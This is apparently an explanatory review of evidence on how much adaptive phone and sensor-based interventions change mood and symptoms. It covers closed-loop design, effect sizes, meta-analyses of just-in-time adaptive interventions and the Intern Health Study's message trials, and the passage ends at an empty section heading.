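# How far adaptive algorithms can steer one person's mental state

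## What it means to steer a mental state, and how trials measure it

Some computer programs try to change how a person feels by reading signs of their state, choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Such a program may be a phone app that sends a message when its user reports stress, or it may run in a smartwatch, a brain implant, a social media feed or a chatbot. Many of the trials come from medicine and psychology, where the aim is to relieve depression, anxiety or stress, but a company that wants more of its users' time can build the same kind of program. For all of these programs, the question is how far they could move a person's mood, up or down, if they had a good reading of that person's state and could act on it all day.

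### The loop

Engineers call a system that measures, acts, measures again and adjusts its next action a closed loop. A thermostat is the household example. For a loop with a person in it, picture an office worker with a mood app on a bad Wednesday:

1. Sensor: the worker's watch has recorded five hours of sleep and hardly any steps since morning. Collecting data like this without asking is passive sensing. At three o'clock the phone also shows a question, "How do you feel right now, from 1 to 10?", and the worker taps 4. That is a momentary self-report (the literature has "ecological momentary assessment").
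2. Estimate: from these readings the program computes a guess at the worker's state, here low mood after a short night.
3. Decision rule: if mood is below 5 and the person is not driving, send something; otherwise do nothing.
4. Action: the phone buzzes and suggests a ten-minute walk. In other systems the action is a chatbot's reply or an electrical pulse.
5. Outcome: at five o'clock the question appears again and the worker taps 5.
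6. Update: the program stores the 5 next to the walk and uses both when it next chooses.

Systems differ most in how they update. In a simple system, the estimate changes from hour to hour, but the rule stays as a programmer wrote it. In reinforcement learning, the program also changes the rule by trying actions and shifting towards those that raised a score, called the reward.

A just-in-time adaptive intervention is a program that uses current data to decide when to offer support and which kind. Few existed for mental health until recently. Van Genugten, Thong and colleagues (2025) searched nine databases in August 2023 for *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* and found five: two for bulimia and one each for depressive rumination, insomnia and stress in pregnancy. They counted only programs whose makers used the name, so the true number is higher.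 Two had a body sensor, one for glucose and one for heart rate, and the others relied on what people typed in. The rumination program asked users questions five times a day and sent a message only if a stressful event in the past three hours had set off brooding and the person was free to read.

The loop can improve or harm wellbeing, and the phrase "optimising against wellbeing" can mean either. To an engineer, optimising against a measure means using it as the target, so the program earns its reward when the worker's 4 becomes a 5. In ordinary English, working against someone's wellbeing means harming it. A program rewarded for minutes of use could do that without anybody intending it, if a worse mood happened to keep the worker scrolling. Both programs can have the same sensor and possible actions.

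### Mood, symptoms and behaviour

"Mental state" covers at least momentary mood and symptoms, which trials measure separately. Momentary mood is how a person feels when asked, such as the worker's rating of 4 or 5. Symptoms build up over weeks, so the standard questionnaires ask about the past two weeks. The PHQ-8 scores depression from 0 to 24 and the GAD-7 scores anxiety from 0 to 21, with higher scores worse. Trials often report behaviour instead of mood or symptoms, meaning what the person does, such as walking, sleeping or opening the app.

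The three can change differently within a single trial. In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, NeCamp (2020) reports on 1,565 American doctors in their first year of training, who received phone messages about mood, activity or sleep in some weeks and none in others. Activity messages slightly raised step counts and sleep messages slightly lengthened sleep, but average mood fell slightly. NeCamp found no long-term effect on the PHQ-9, which is the PHQ-8 plus a question about suicidal thoughts.

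Part of the reason is that a brief effect shrinks when averaged over a whole day. A message that lifts mood by 0.3 points for one hour lifts the average of a sixteen-hour day by about 0.02. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) gives other reasons why an immediate effect in a health app may not lead to the final goal. The designers may have had the wrong theory of what leads to what, or people may compensate, as when someone takes the suggested walk and then walks less for the rest of the day. The final goal can also be many steps from the immediate one. In the smoking program that *Missing data in microrandomized trials* uses as its example, the prompts aim to get people to use a self-control technique within the hour, while the final goal is seven days without a cigarette by week twelve.

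A questionnaire score can also differ from what a person felt at the time, because it is a remembered summary. *Are Retrospective Assessments Means of People's Experiences?* describes some participants whose summary was close to the average of their momentary ratings even though those ratings varied widely, and others whose summary was far off even though their ratings hardly changed. In *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*, ratings of "cheerful" and "relaxed" changed most from one prompt to the next, and ratings of "lonely", "sad" and "insecure" changed least. A program that can change how cheerful someone feels within a day may therefore have little effect on how lonely they feel.

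### Effect size

A gain of a third of a point means little until one knows how much mood varies anyway. The effect size therefore divides the difference between treated and untreated people by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, the usual measure of spread. The interns supply a realistic spread: NeCamp gives their weekly average mood a mean of 7.21 and an SD of 1.43. Take a scale from 1 to 10 with those figures, and suppose a treated group averages 7.50 while an untreated group averages 7.21. Then

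effect size = (7.50 − 7.21) / 1.43 = 0.20

which convention calls small. A large effect, 0.8, would take 1.14 points. Trials of adaptive apps, when pooled, come to about 0.15, or a fifth of a point.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations places the average treated person above 58 percent of untreated people, and an effect of 0.8 places them above 79 percent. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. The scale also limits how far scores can move. A score of 7.21 is just under two standard deviations from the top and more than four from the bottom.

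The labels "small" and "large" come from ordinary trials, and NeCamp cautions that there is no agreement on what they should mean for the effect of a single message or a week of messages.

### Before and after

The office worker went from 4 to 5 after the walk. It is tempting to credit the walk with a point, and many app makers do the equivalent when they advertise how much their users improved. But a person who usually sits at 7 and has just reported a 4 will probably report something higher later on, whatever the phone does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the correlation between two measurements is r, and the average has not changed, the expected second score is

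mean + r × (first score − mean)

Suppose a trial enrols people whose mood score is 5, from a population with the interns' mean of 7.21 and a correlation of 0.6 between starting and final scores. Without treatment, their expected final score is 5.88. That rise of 0.88 points, or 0.62 SDs, is about four times the pooled effect of adaptive apps. If they use an app that adds 0.21 points, their expected rise is 1.1 points, of which the app causes about a fifth.

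Real recovery adds to that. People look for help when they feel bad, and many bad spells end without it. Some people also feel better because they signed up, or because someone or something asks how they are every day.

The remedy is a control group of people from the same pool, at the same low point, who do not get the action. They also drift back and recover, so subtracting their change removes those causes from the result. The remaining effect depends heavily on what the control group received. In an invented but plausible example, users of an adaptive app finish at 6.40, people on a waiting list at 5.90, people who only answer the daily mood question at 6.20, and people who receive the same messages at random times at 6.35. The app's effect size is 0.35 against the waiting list, 0.14 against the mood question, and 0.03 against the random messages. All three are correct, but they measure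 different things. The waiting-list comparison measures the effect of the whole package, including hope and attention, and people who know that help is coming may put off other remedies, which widens the gap. Only the comparison with random messages isolates the targeting gain, the extra effect of choosing when and what to deliver, so it is the one that matters for a claim about *adaptive* algorithms. The size of that gain depends on how much an action's benefit varies from moment to moment.

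### Two kinds of trial

An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person once, at random, to treatment or control, and compares the groups weeks later. Random assignment tends to balance the groups on everything else, including factors nobody measured. This design can show whether a treatment changed symptoms after two months, but it shows little about which of several hundred messages helped, or when.

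A micro-randomised trial randomises treatment repeatedly within each person. At every decision point, perhaps five times a day, software chooses at random whether to act, and researchers then compare what follows an action with what follows none. Qian and colleagues explain the design through HeartSteps, an app that suggested short walks and stretches to 37 sedentary adults. Each person had 210 decision points over 42 days, with a 60 percent chance of a suggestion whenever one was appropriate (never while driving, for example). The outcome was the number of steps in the next half hour. Suggestions raised it by about 14 percent on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 31 percent. The effect declined steeply, from 66 percent on the first day to 16 percent by the middle of the study and, according to the fitted straight line, to nothing after about four weeks.

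That decline matters for a program that acts all day. Qian and colleagues stress that the effect of one message depends on the schedule around it, since a person may pay attention to a message sent every other day but stop looking at the same message if it arrives four times a day. Multiplying the effect of a single action by the number of actions therefore doesn't give their combined effect.

The micro-randomised trial is also good at finding moderators, measured conditions that change how well an action works, such as last week's mood. A loop needs moderators for its decision rule.

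### One person and the average

Y(1) is the worker's five o'clock mood with the walk suggestion, and Y(0) is their mood at that time without it. The effect on this worker, on this Wednesday, is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because only one of the two ever happens. Randomised trials instead estimate an average effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], over many people. A micro-randomised trial averages over people and moments, or over those moments that share some condition. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits*, a review of such methods, credits the design with effects "at the individual level". This overstates what the standard analysis provides, which is an average across the individuals who supplied the data.

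An average of 0.15 could mean that everyone gains 0.15, or that a quarter of people gain 0.6 and the rest nothing. It could also include people whom the program makes worse.

Patterns across people also do not carry over to one person through time. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example from typing. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more errors when typing faster. Their data show a milder version for mood. In a sample of 78 people, 43 of them with anxiety or depression, who answered questions four times a day for a month, depressed mood and worry correlated at 0.71 across people. The correlation within a person averaged 0.40, with an SD of 0.22, so the two were nearly unrelated for some people and rose and fell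 almost together for others. With that many answers per person, chance would produce an SD of only about 0.07, so most of the difference between people is real. A program that treats worry as a sign of depression will work well for some users and badly for others, and group data cannot be used to identify which.

*Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood* reports that 48 to 57 percent of the variance in feeling "insecure", "lonely" and "sad" is between people, because some generally feel worse than others. The remaining 43 to 52 percent is within one person over time, and this share is generally larger for feelings that fluctuate more. The size of an effect therefore depends on whether it is compared with variation across the group or within one person. As a rough guess, if the same split applies to the interns' SD of 1.43, one intern's own mood would vary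 with an SD of 0.9 to 1.0. The gain of 0.29 points, which was 0.20 SD relative to the whole group, would then be about 0.3 SD relative to that intern's usual variation.

Researchers can also run the experiment on a single person. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* defends this approach on the ground that an average need not be true of most people in the group. But estimates from one person are noisy. Suppose one person has 210 decision points, as in HeartSteps, with an action at half of them and moods that vary independently from one point to the next. The estimated effect then has a standard error of 2/√210, or 0.14 of that person's own SD, which is too large to detect an effect of 0.15 SD reliably. Real moods aren't quite independent, which usually makes the estimate less precise. An 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small takes about 1,400 decision points, or nine months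 of answering mood questions five times a day. An effect of 0.8 SD would take about 50 decision points, or ten days.

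## Twenty-three trials of adaptive apps, pooled

The pooled effect of 0.15 for adaptive apps comes from a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many trials into a weighted average. In *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions*, Von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr (2025) searched three databases in May 2025 for trials published since 2018. They found 33 suitable trials but dropped ten, almost a third, because they could not get missing data from the trials' researchers. Nobody knows whether those ten did better or worse than the rest. The remaining 23 had 2,563 participants, mostly women, with an average age of 34.

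To qualify, an app had to deliver help during daily life and include momentary self-report, and the trial had to measure depression, anxiety or positive wellbeing in adults before and after. Von Lützow and colleagues coded a program as just-in-time adaptive if it tailored its support to the user's state at that moment. They coded the others as "ecological momentary interventions", which use a simpler trigger, such as a fixed time of day. They took one outcome from each study so that no participant was counted twice.

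The programs had little else in common. About half used exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour. Others taught mindfulness, gratitude or hope. They lasted from one week to six months. Their users included people with anxiety disorders, cancer patients, new mothers and students who procrastinate.

### Results against controls

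The effect size is Hedges' g, which includes a slight correction for small samples. The last column assumes scores follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Trials | People | Effect size (95% confidence interval) | Controls who did worse than the average app user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 22 | 2,045 | 0.15 (0.05 to 0.26) | 56% (52 to 60) |
| Symptoms of depression or anxiety | 13 | 1,449 | 0.21 (0.10 to 0.31) | 58% (54 to 62) |
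| Positive wellbeing | 8 | 582 | 0.03 (−0.19 to 0.25) | 51% (42 to 60) |

One study had incomplete data for its control group, which leaves 22, and the split by outcome omits one outlier.

If the PHQ-8 has a standard deviation of 5 points among people in such trials, an effect of 0.21 is about one point out of 24, with a confidence interval from half a point to one and a half. A group that would have averaged 12 without the app would average 11 with it, still above the usual threshold of 10 for moderate depression. A randomly chosen app user would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen control 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the app had no effect.

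The wellbeing result is close to zero but imprecise. On the interns' mood scale from 1 to 10, its interval runs from a loss of 0.27 points to a gain of 0.36, which rules out a large average benefit but not a modest one. The difference between the effects on symptoms and on wellbeing could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). Programs that aim directly at good feelings may do a little better. Tomczyk and Ewert (2025), in *Positive changes in daily life?*, pooled trials of positive-psychology exercises delivered in daily life and found an effect of 0.29 on positive feelings across six studies, at the edge of statistical significance.

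The trials had fairly similar results. Von Lützow and colleagues attribute only 20 percent of the variation between trials to real differences, and the rest to chance. With about 93 people per trial, that implies a spread in true effects of very roughly 0.1, so one of the best programs might have an effect of 0.35. This spread is only between programs, and users of the same program could still differ a great deal.

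The effect was statistically significant only in the nine trials that compared the app with another intervention (0.16, interval 0.03 to 0.29), even though comparison with a waiting list usually makes a treatment look more effective. Von Lützow and colleagues conclude that the choice of control group "significantly influences effect sizes", but their own test found no significant difference between the four types of control (p = 0.80). The same true effect can easily be significant in nine trials and not in a smaller set.

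The 0.16 is still the most useful of these figures, because people who get another intervention also get some hope and attention. But it does not isolate the gain from targeting. In one trial for social anxiety, the controls used a self-monitoring app while the treated group did mindfulness exercises, so the groups differed in what they received as well as when.

### The larger follow-up figures

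Nine of the studies contacted people again after the program ended, and the effects at follow-up were much larger: 0.92 at one month, 0.45 at three to six months and 0.65 overall. These figures don't necessarily mean that a small effect quadruples once people stop using the app.

These figures measure how much app users had improved since they enrolled, without subtracting the change in a control group. The chart's caption describes them as a "baseline to follow-up comparison in the intervention group". The four trials behind the 0.92 include the one that von Lützow and colleagues left out of the main comparison because its control data were incomplete.

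The figures therefore still include regression to the mean and ordinary recovery. In the earlier example, people who enrolled with a mood of 5 were expected to improve by 0.62 SDs without any treatment, which is nearly all of the 0.65. The real trials had different entry rules and measures, so we can't subtract 0.62 from 0.65, but it is large enough that the follow-up result is not evidence of a lasting effect. The drop from 0.92 to 0.45 is not evidence that the effect fades either, because the two figures come from different trials.

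Von Lützow and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the benefits probably last up to six months, and that programs shorter than six weeks have longer-lasting effects (0.71 versus 0.52). The second claim has the same flaw as the first, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Most of the nine trials had usable control groups, so a proper comparison at follow-up should be possible.

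The two methods can give very different results for the same program. SenseSupport, the eating-disorder program with a glucose sensor reviewed by van Genugten and colleagues, ran alongside weekly CBT for 30 people, and its researchers switched it on and off every two weeks. Binge eating fell by 2.07 SDs over the twelve weeks. But when the researchers compared the "on" weeks with the "off" weeks on several measures of restricted eating, only the desire for an empty stomach differed, by 0.25.

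### How much adaptation the trials tested

Von Lützow and colleagues coded only eight of the 23 programs as just-in-time adaptive. The 23 ranged from a lifestyle-coaching app for people with fatty liver disease, which acted at fixed times, to an app for distressed cancer patients, which used an AI algorithm to track symptoms and app use and decide when to intervene. The meta-analysis has no separate result for the eight adaptive programs, and it probably could not have detected a difference between their effect and that of the others. With trials of this size, the difference would have to be about 0.26, more than the average program's entire effect, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

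Von Lützow and colleagues checked the studies for flaws that could bias each result, such as people dropping out or not using the app, and rated only one of the 23 at low risk. That study, a pilot trial of a chatbot for students who procrastinate, was one of the eight. Two of the four studies at high risk were also among the eight. All outcomes were self-reported, and people generally know whether they have been using a new app.

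Few of these programs did much sensing, either. Programs had to use momentary self-report to be included, and even among the five that van Genugten and colleagues reviewed, only two had a sensor. The glucose sensor gave a reading every five minutes, though the researchers received only 67 percent of the readings they expected. Most of the other programs had to wait for the user to fill in a questionnaire, typically a few times a day, and could miss a bad moment in between. How accurately a phone or watch can detect a bad moment is a separate question.

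The decision rules were simple too. All five programs used the same rule for every user and kept it fixed over time. Only one checked whether the person was free to respond. Guan (2026), in *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, describes similarly simple rules in a more recent and much larger set of 61 adaptive health programs for people aged 10 to 25. Most relied on what users reported and acted when a symptom passed a threshold. Every study had at least one methodological problem, and the programs varied too much to pool their results.

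So the pooled effect of 0.15 mostly reflects delivering psychological exercises by phone at roughly sensible times. Very little of the evidence comes from apps that continuously monitor a user and learn what works for that person.

### Why earlier estimates were larger

In *Changing Mental Health and Positive Psychological Well-Being Using Ecological Momentary Interventions*, Versluis, Verkuil and colleagues (2016) pooled 13 controlled trials and estimated an effect of 0.40, more than twice the newer figure. Many of the trials were tiny, and one had four people in each group. Small trials are more likely to be published when their results are good, and Versluis and colleagues found the pattern this produces, in which the smallest studies report the largest benefits. When they used a standard method to fill in the studies that seemed to be missing, the estimate fell to 0.23 (0.04 to 0.42),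 close to the 0.21 that von Lützow and colleagues found for symptoms.

Human help may explain some of the remaining difference. In many of the older programs, a therapist also worked with the user. Users with professional support improved by 0.73 from baseline, and users of a stand-alone program by 0.45. Those figures have the same weakness as the follow-up results, but the gap fits other research on internet treatments.

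Wang and Miller (2020), in *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)*, reported far larger effects from 33 studies, with effects of 1.65 against waiting lists and 0.89 against treatments that were not adaptive. An effect of 1.65 would put the average treated person ahead of 95 percent of controls. The studies' outcomes included blood glucose control and recovery from alcoholism, so these figures are not estimates for mood. Among studies that measured change from baseline, people improved by 0.79, less than half the effect against waiting lists. Either people on the waiting lists got much worse, or the two sets of studies had little in common. Van Genugten and colleagues add that most of the studies were too small to be statistically reliable.

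*Using a complexity science approach to evaluate the effectiveness* (2023) reports another large estimate, 0.77, for objectively measured health behaviour. All the studies behind it compared people before and after the intervention.

A newer meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Adaptive Digital Interventions Triggered by Passive Sensing for Sleep Improvement* (Alyafei, Hussein and Al Abdulla, 2026), pooled twelve trials and reported an effect of 3.22 on time spent awake during the night. That would put the average treated person ahead of 99.9 percent of controls, which is implausible for any sleep treatment. The estimate is also irrelevant to closed loops, because the pooled trials include ones of ceiling lights in nursing homes, self-hypnosis recordings and melatonin, and in several of these the wrist motion sensor only measured sleep and did not trigger anything.

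*Effectiveness of Ecological Momentary Interventions*, a meta-analysis of trials in people with rheumatic diseases, gives a more believable estimate. Across four studies, depression was 0.18 SDs lower with the app than without it, though the interval around that estimate just includes zero.

### Current designs or the method itself

Von Lützow and colleagues argue that their results reflect "current implementations rather than their full potential". This is reasonable, given how little adaptation the trials contained. Weak results from fixed rules and occasional questionnaires don't show the limits of a system that senses all day and learns. Some obvious programs do not exist yet. In *Just in Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavioral Activation in Patients with Depression*, Chakhssi, Nuij and colleagues (2026) plan to build one around behavioural activation, a standard treatment that gets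 depressed people to take up activities again. They write that nobody has studied this before.

Timing may also matter. *Addressing mental health with daily-life ecological momentary interventions (ALERT)* (2026), a micro-randomised trial in people at increased risk of mental disorders, suggests that exercises in accepting one's feelings may help more when a person is more distressed.

However, adaptive methods have unused potential only if adapting adds something, and the direct tests so far are discouraging. Van Genugten and colleagues describe a trial of 55 people with bulimia. Everyone had weekly CBT and an app for recording meals and moods, and about half also received messages that the app chose based on those records. Both groups improved, with no difference between them. A trial that small can reliably detect only an effect size of about 0.75 or more, so it could have missed a useful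 gain, but probably not a very large one. The rumination program's much larger effect, 2.5 on the number of brooding episodes, came from a trial of 18 people in which the control group received nothing.

*A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs* (Schaeuffele, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) collected 13 randomised trials that compared a personalised version of an internet treatment with a standard one. Twelve found no significant mental health benefit from personalisation. In the exception, which had 56 participants, half chose their own modules and how often and in what way they got support, while the other half got the standard program with weekly written guidance. The largest trial, with 1,089 depressed people, was big enough to detect an effect of about 0.17 from personalised guidance but did not find one. Personalising in these trials mostly meant picking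 modules or writing individual feedback, which is very different from adjusting treatment hour by hour. The review also cites an earlier meta-analysis of nine studies, not limited to internet treatments, in which personalised therapy beat standard therapy by 0.22.

Improving an app's content may be a more reliable way to increase its effect, and it requires no adaptation. *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses* (2026) covers 169 trials and reports that apps with more active elements worked better. This is a comparison between trials, so apps with more elements may also differ in other ways.

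*Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* argues that researchers must first find out what drives a person's symptoms from moment to moment, because a program that acts at the wrong time could trigger the process it is meant to stop. If so, more sensing and more frequent action would make a badly designed program worse.

We therefore still don't know how well the method could work, and pooling more trials like these will not tell us. That would take a trial in which everyone's messages come from the same set and only the method of choosing them differs. The StayWell trial of a learning text-message program comes closer to this than most of the 23.

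## Phone notifications to medical interns

NeCamp's trial in the 2018 Intern Health Study is well suited to testing whether targeting messages helps, because it sent all the interns messages from the same pool in randomly chosen weeks. It followed 1,565 interns for 26 weeks, which gives about 40,000 person-weeks of data. Medical interns become depressed at several times the rate of the general population, and about half of those in the trial had already had an episode of depression.

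### What the interns received

Each intern wore a Fitbit, which recorded steps and sleep. An app prompted them to rate their mood from 1 to 10 every evening. Each week, software randomly assigned each intern to mood messages, activity messages, sleep messages or no messages, with an equal chance of each. In weeks with messages, an intern had a 50% chance of getting one each day, or about 3.5 a week, always at 3 p.m.

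Half the messages were tips, such as "Treat yourself to your favorite meal. You've earned it!" The rest were "life insights" based on data. One gave the intern's range of moods over the past two weeks and added, "The average intern's daily mood goes down by 7.5% after intern year begins." That message could plausibly make somebody feel worse. Another told an intern that they had averaged "117 to 17,169 steps per day" before the internship.

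The software chose messages without regard to the intern's state, and the wording was the same in good weeks and bad. The trial therefore tested which rule an adaptive program should use, rather than an adaptive program itself.

### Mood after good and bad weeks

NeCamp's model predicts this week's average mood, Y, from last week's average mood, M, and from Z, which is 1 in a message week and 0 otherwise. X stands for other things known beforehand, such as mood before the internship:

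expected Y = a₀X + a₁M + b₀Z + b₁ZM

The effect of a week of messages is the prediction for Z = 1 minus the prediction for Z = 0, which is b₀ + b₁M. If b₁ is negative, messages work better after bad weeks.

For each additional point in the previous week's average mood, the effect of messages on mood fell by 0.052 points (b₁ = −0.052, 95 percent confidence interval −0.081 to −0.023). Messages raised mood by 0.19 points (0.14 SD) after a week in which mood averaged 3, and lowered it by 0.12 points (0.08 SD) after a week in which it averaged 9. The comparison with message-free weeks rules out regression to the mean as the explanation.

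The gain of 0.19 applies to very few weeks. If weekly moods followed a bell curve, only about one week in 600 would average 3 or lower, and one in ten would average 9 or higher. There are probably more very low weeks than a bell curve predicts, but most weeks are still far above 3. Across all weeks, messages slightly lowered mood. NeCamp's slides on the trial, *Developing mHealth Interventions to Improve Mood, Activity, and Sleep for Medical Interns*, put the average effect at −0.029 points (p = 0.003), or 0.02 SD. The raw averages in *Incorporating Auxiliary Variables to Improve the Efficiency of Time-Varying Treatment Effect Estimation* (2023) are 7.14 for message weeks and 7.16 for the others, a difference so small that only a very large trial could detect it.

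If the average effect is negative, the messages must have lowered reported mood in at least some weeks. Nobody knows why. NeCamp suggests that advice on feeling better may frustrate people who already feel good, and Qian and colleagues warn that badly timed notifications irritate people. A message about mood might also change how an intern rates their mood without changing how they feel.

The topic of the message made little difference. Among interns whose mood had averaged 3 the week before, sleep messages raised mood by 0.23 points, mood messages by 0.19 and activity messages by 0.16.

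On average, activity messages added 123 steps a day and sleep messages added two minutes a night, though neither result was quite statistically significant. The effects again depended on the previous week. Sleep messages added eight minutes a night after a week of five-hour nights but reduced sleep by five minutes after a week of eight-hour nights. Activity messages added 165 steps a day after a week averaging 5,625 steps but reduced the count by 60 after a week averaging 12,100. When NeCamp let the effect follow a curve, the harm to sleep and steps after good weeks shrank to about zero, so the apparent harm may only have come from fitting a straight line. This explanation is less convincing for mood, because the average effect on mood was itself negative.

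Shi, Wu and Dempsey (2021) reanalysed the trial in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation*, allowing for interns in the same medical specialty responding alike. The mood result held, with a slightly steeper slope of −0.066. The result for steps was no longer significant, and NeCamp had already found that it depended on the method used to fill in missing data.

To look for long-term effects, the researchers also randomly assigned about a quarter of the enrolled interns to get no messages at all. The two groups did not differ detectably on the PHQ-9. With about 1,565 and 570 people in the groups, the comparison could reliably detect an effect of about 0.14 SD, but only if everyone filled in the questionnaire. A benefit as large as the 0.21 for symptoms in the pooled app trials is therefore unlikely, but the comparison could easily have missed a smaller one.

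### The best and worst timing

NeCamp proposes sending messages only when an intern's mood averaged below 7 over the previous week. The paper does not estimate how much this would help, but its figures allow a rough calculation.

1. The effects at 3 and 9 put the point where messages stop helping at about 6.7. The effect of a week of messages is then 0.052 × (6.7 − last week's mood).
2. Suppose weekly moods follow a bell curve with the trial's mean of 7.21 and SD of 1.43. Then 36 percent of weeks fall below 6.7, by 0.97 points on average.
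3. Messages after those weeks add 0.052 × 0.97, or 0.051 points. Averaged over all weeks, that is 0.36 × 0.051, or 0.018 points.
4. The other 64 percent of weeks are above 6.7, by 1.35 points on average. Messages after those weeks subtract 0.070 points, which is 0.045 points averaged over all weeks.

| Rule | Weeks with messages | Change in average mood, in points | In SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send only after weeks below 6.7 | 36% | +0.018 | +0.013 |
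| Never send | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Send in a random 36% of weeks | 36% | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| Always send | 100% | −0.027 | −0.019 |
| Send only after weeks above 6.7 | 64% | −0.045 | −0.031 |

An intern would report one extra point on one evening every eight weeks under the best rule, and one point less on one evening every three weeks under the worst. The best rule gains 0.028 points, or 0.02 SD, over sending the same number of messages at random. NeCamp's cutoff of 7 does almost exactly as well as 6.7.

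These figures are uncertain, but the effect stays small, below 0.03 SD, in all the variations below. If the average effect stays the same and the slope varies across its confidence interval, the best rule gains between 0.004 and 0.034 points. The slope of −0.066 from the reanalysis gives a gain of 0.025 points. Even without assuming a bell curve, no distribution with this mean and SD could raise the gain from the original slope above 0.026 points. A rule that also chose the topic would always choose sleep messages and gain 0.033 points, though that figure relies on picking the best of three noisy estimates.

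A better closed loop could still gain more. This rule uses only one moderator, and any closed loop gains more when the program can predict more of the variation in an action's effect. For example, a message might work differently on a day off, but the researchers had no reliable record of interns' work schedules. The messages also had weak effects. If a stronger action followed the same pattern with every effect ten times as large, the best rule would gain 0.13 SD, close to the pooled effect of adaptive apps.

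The calculation also covers only one week at a time. If some of each week's gain lasted into the next, the total would be larger. The PHQ-9 result does not rule this out, because the interns in that comparison got messages at random, and those messages slightly lowered their mood on average.

### What the rule would do for one intern

The SD of 1.43 combines differences between interns with changes in each intern's mood over time, so gains for individual interns differ widely from the average of 0.018 points. For an intern whose weekly mood averages 7.21 with an SD of 0.95, in line with the earlier rough guess for variation within a person, the best rule would raise average mood by only 0.009 points.

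An intern with the same variation but an average mood of 5 would be below 6.7 in nearly every week, so the rule would almost always send messages, raising the intern's mood by about 0.09 points. Choosing which weeks to send messages would add less than 0.001 points compared with sending them every week.

The slope of −0.052 could mean that messages help anyone who has just had a bad week, or that they help people whose mood is generally low. If the second is true, a few questions at the start would identify whom to message, and tracking mood every day would add little. NeCamp found that sex and a history of depression only weakly moderated the effect, which is some evidence against an explanation based on fixed differences between people. The question remains open because the model does not separate an intern's usual mood from last week's departure from it.

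The trial is even less useful for predicting how one intern will respond in a particular week. Bose and Dempsey (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects in a Multiple Decision Point Framework*, tried three prediction methods, using each intern's sex and their mood, sleep and steps from the previous week and from before the internship. They calculated ranges meant to contain the true effect on that intern 95 percent of the time. For mood, the ranges averaged 5.6 to 6.0 points wide on a scale from 1 to 10.

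Ranges that wide could come from ordinary variation in mood, so they do not show that some interns gained three points. Nobody can observe the effect on one intern directly, so Bose and Dempsey used a stand-in that also contains the usual ups and downs of mood. Only a quarter of weeks had no messages, and to compensate, the method multiplies any departure from the expected mood in those weeks by four. By a rough calculation, unpredictable variation of just over half a point in weekly mood would produce ranges this wide even if every intern responded identically. The data are therefore consistent both with interns responding alike and with some responding much more than others. A program with only these data could not identify which interns would respond more.

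### Other early micro-randomised trials

NeCamp lists three micro-randomised trials that had published effect sizes by 2020. The effect was 0.074 for HeartSteps, the app that suggested short walks, and 0.1 and 0.2 for the other two. NeCamp describes the interns' results as similar, since most were between 0.05 and 0.15. But those figures include effects after unusually good or bad weeks, and the average effect on the interns' mood was −0.02.

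HeartSteps also had an easier target, since it counted steps in the half hour after a suggestion. A person can raise that count by walking round the building. An intern's average mood for the week is harder to change with a few messages because long shifts and lost sleep also affect it.

NeCamp found no strong evidence that the effects on interns changed over six months, whereas responses in HeartSteps faded. Interns got a message every other day in some weeks and none in others, while HeartSteps participants could get several suggestions a day. The lighter schedule may have prevented fatigue, or there may have been too little effect to fade.

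NeCamp cites two earlier studies that give some support for timing messages. In both, researchers decided in advance what would trigger a message. Participants in one study received messages when their mood was outside its usual range, and those in the other received them when stress or bad feelings were high. Both studies reported that the timing helped.

### Later groups of interns

The Intern Health Study, which enrols new interns every year, replaced messages with week-long team competitions in 2020. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of gamified team competition as mHealth intervention for medical interns*, analysed 1,779 interns over twelve weeks and found that competing on steps added 106 steps a day. Competing on sleep did not lengthen sleep overall. The effect of competition on mood was 0.02 points with a standard error of 0.02, so a benefit much above 0.06 points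 is unlikely. The extra steps seemed to fall from 185 a day in the first week to 26 in the twelfth, but this could be chance.

Messages returned in 2022. The trial registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Intern Health Study 2022 and 2023 (IHS)*, covers 2,562 interns and describes a daily random draw, with even odds, between a message and none. Some messages offered emotional support and others practical support, and some stressed what an intern stood to gain and others what they stood to lose. The registration mentions no tailoring to the intern's data.

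The 2024 trial tailored its messages to interns' recent data. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Intern Health Study 2024 (IHS)*, its software drew at random from 358 sets of messages, each with three versions for people whose recent mood, steps or sleep were low, moderate or high, and a fourth for people with no data. This addresses NeCamp's suggestion that advice on feeling better annoys people who already feel good. If that annoyance causes the harm after good weeks, suitable wording should remove the harm and raise the average effect on mood above zero. The trial finished in June 2025 with 1,047 interns, but the University of Michigan, which runs the study, does not appear to have published results from it or from the 2022 and 2023 groups.

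For the 2025 group, whose registration Syfrah (2025) reproduces, the researchers used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make some of the choices. Each day it determines whether to send a message, which of five therapeutic approaches to use and whether to include the intern's own data. All the interns are in one group, so there is no parallel group receiving messages at random. The algorithm uses a pool of 358 message sets, as the 2024 trial did, so comparing the two years would give a rough estimate of what the learning adds, though the interns and their working conditions would differ. The 2025 trial was due to end in June 2026, and another with a learning algorithm, listed in Tundra Space's *Intern Health Study 2026*, runs until June 2027.

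## One learning method tried on mood and on walking

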